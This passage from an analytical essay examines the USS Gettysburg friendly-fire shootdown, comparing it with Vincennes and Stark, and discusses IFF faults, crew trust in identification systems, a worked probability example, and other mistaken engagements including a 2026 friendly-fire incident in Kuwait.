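The Navy's official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little training with the strike group, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the group. It does not mention IFF. But Navy officers told reporters that since the incident the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and had made 15 changes to combat training. The spending suggests that the Navy took the equipment faults more seriously than its summary implies.

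The best evidence that equipment alone did not cause the shootdown comes from other ships. A Navy officer said the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board", and that more than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting. If many of them had the same fault, most of their crews evidently avoided shooting down American jets. The argument is similar to the one based on Sides, but it draws on more ships.

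The Gettysburg case has some of the same weaknesses. The fault may have been worse on Gettysburg, and other crews may have known about it or met fewer jets returning during an attack. Near misses on other ships may also have gone unreported. A fair test would compare how often crews on ships with and without the fault misidentified friendly aircraft, and how often those errors went uncorrected. On the available evidence, the case supports having both working identification equipment and a crew that questions it.

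The Gettysburg incident does not support extending automatic fire from Phalanx to a ship's long-range missiles. An automatic system that relied on the same "unknown" labels could have made the same mistake faster, and might have fired on the third jet as well. It is unclear why the crew held fire on that jet, but they were able to because the weapon needed a human command. This concern applies less to Phalanx, which depends much less on IFF.

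### Trusting an identification system too much or too little

The crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg made opposite errors in how they used their equipment. On Vincennes, the computer held the correct altitude, but Golf Whiskey believed what his colleagues told him. Gettysburg's crew, according to Breaking Defense, relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Telling crews to trust the system more would have helped Golf Whiskey but might have made Gettysburg's mistake worse.

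Invented figures can illustrate how much depended on knowing about the IFF fault. Suppose there is a one in five chance, before checking IFF, that a contact is a missile, which is odds of 0.25 to 1. A missile never sends a friendly reply. Suppose also that when IFF is working, only one friendly jet in 100 fails to show as friendly. A missing reply is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a jet, which raises the odds to 25 to 1, or a probability of 96 per cent. If a fault prevents half of all friendly jets from showing as friendly, a missing reply is only twice as likely from a missile, and the odds rise only to 0.5 to 1, or 33 per cent.

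The screen would look the same in both cases, so an operator who did not know about the fault would treat weak evidence as nearly conclusive.

Even a 33 per cent probability might seem to justify firing if only lives counted. With two people in the jet, the threshold is 5 per cent, the same as for an F-14, assuming losses like those on Stark. The investigators' criticism of the captain makes more sense if the other signs had made the probability much lower, or if he could have waited for a check without much danger. They found that people had both the information and the time, which suggests that both were partly true.

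A clearer display would not have been enough if it showed only the contact and not the condition of the equipment. The TADMUS prototype drew on data already in the ship's system, so it could have presented a missing IFF reply clearly without showing that the receiver was faulty. Its panel of evidence and assumptions could have helped if it had included "IFF is working" as an assumption to check. Better training on watch changes could also have helped, because the outgoing operators could have told their replacements about the fault. Captain Brindel's mistake about the setting of Stark's Phalanx was a similar failure.

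### Other mistaken engagements

Like Gettysburg, a German warship fired at its own side in the Red Sea. In February 2024, according to Business Insider, it mistakenly targeted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, but its missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned. The case suggests that counts of aircraft lost understate how often ships fire at the wrong target.

A friendly-fire incident in Kuwait in 2026 may eventually provide more evidence about automation, though it did not involve a ship. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* attributes it to a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot air-defence missile, citing what it calls the general consensus, but also notes that anonymous sources in the Wall Street Journal blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. When the article was published, the American and Kuwaiti governments had acknowledged friendly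 fire but had not explained how it happened. If a Patriot was responsible, investigators would still have to establish what the software and its operators each did. If a pilot fired, the incident would provide little evidence about automated ground or ship defences.
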